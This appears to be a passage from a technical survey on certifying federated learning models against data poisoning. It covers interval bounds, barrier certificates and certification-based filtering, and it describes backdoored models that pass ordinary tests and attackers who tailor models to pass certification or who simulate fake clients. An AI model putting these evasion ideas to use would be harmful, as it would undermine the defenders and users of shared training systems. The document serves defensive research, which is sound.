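Lorenz and colleagues instead extend interval bounds to the training process. Every weight becomes a range, and each training step updates the range to cover all permitted changes to the training data. The final ranges then go into an interval calculation for the perturbed test input. The difficulty is that the ranges widen quickly. Take a model with one weight w that predicts wx, and train it from w = 0 on a single example whose correct output is 1 and whose input x an attacker can set anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. With the loss ½(wx − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.5, two steps give:

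| Training step | Possible values of w | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.88 |

After two steps, the computed range is five times too wide because interval arithmetic lets x take different values in different parts of the calculation. Lorenz and colleagues showed that the method is feasible on two datasets, using central rather than federated training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids the overly wide ranges by encoding a training run in a single optimisation problem, but the result covers only one choice of initial weights and data order.

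In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) use one framework to certify networks against changes to both training data and test inputs. They train networks on many poisoned datasets and fit a function, called a barrier certificate, that separates training runs with acceptable final accuracy from the rest. The certified radius is the largest data change for which test accuracy falls by no more than a chosen amount. They report nontrivial radii on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. The guarantee covers accuracy over the whole test set, so individual predictions may still change. It also has a small probability of failing on a new training run, and a deliberate attacker might find such a run.

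### Using input certificates to detect poisoning

In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021), Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues used input certificates to detect corrupted models during training. In their experiments, 175 of 500 clients were malicious and five clients took part in each round. The server's median aggregation could tolerate two malicious clients per round, but nearly a quarter of random draws would include three or more. Those clients could replace the global model with one that only seemed robust.

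The server certified each new model on data it had set aside and rejected the model if the results were much worse than in the previous round. On MNIST, this exposed differences that an ordinary attack missed:

| Model | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under attack at 0.25 | Certified accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adversarial training | 98.8% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Defensive distillation | 97.2% | 95.2% | 0% |
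| Hidden backdoor | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0% |

This is a useful filter, but it doesn't limit what malicious clients can do to a prediction. An attacker who knows which images the server certifies can train a model to pass certification on those images and remain weak elsewhere. Zizzo and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and did not get a working model, but their result covers only one attack.

A certificate for the final model is correct for the weights the server has, even if those weights were poisoned, so the certified prediction may be the one the attacker wanted. Poisoning can also shrink the certified radii. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that does this to networks trained for randomized smoothing, including those trained with MACER.

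### How much protection the certificates give

The certificates with the fewest assumptions about the attack tolerate few malicious clients in large federations. Panda and colleagues calculate that in a federation of more than about 10,000 devices, a voting scheme whose groups each contain 1% of the devices provides no guarantee once attackers control more than 0.5% of all devices. Smaller groups would raise this limit, but their models would be less accurate. CRFL avoids training hundreds of models by assuming a convex loss and a single round of attack, but neither assumption is safe for a deployed neural network.

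These limits matter less if large-scale poisoning is hard. An attacker would need 50,000 phones to control 0.5% of a network of 10 million, and a small group of malicious phones would rarely take part in training. If a server picks 100 of 100,000 devices each round, an attacker with ten devices has about a 1% chance of having any of them picked in a given round. A certificate against 249 malicious clients could then be enough, even though that is a tiny share of the network.

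But this argument depends on each malicious client requiring a real device. Cao and colleagues point out that one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones, so the difficulty of an attack depends on how strictly the server checks new clients. The argument also doesn't help a federation of 30 hospitals, where an attacker who compromises one member controls 3% of the clients and may take part in every round. Voting suits that case better because 15 groups can tolerate up to seven malicious members, but each model would then learn from only about two hospitals.
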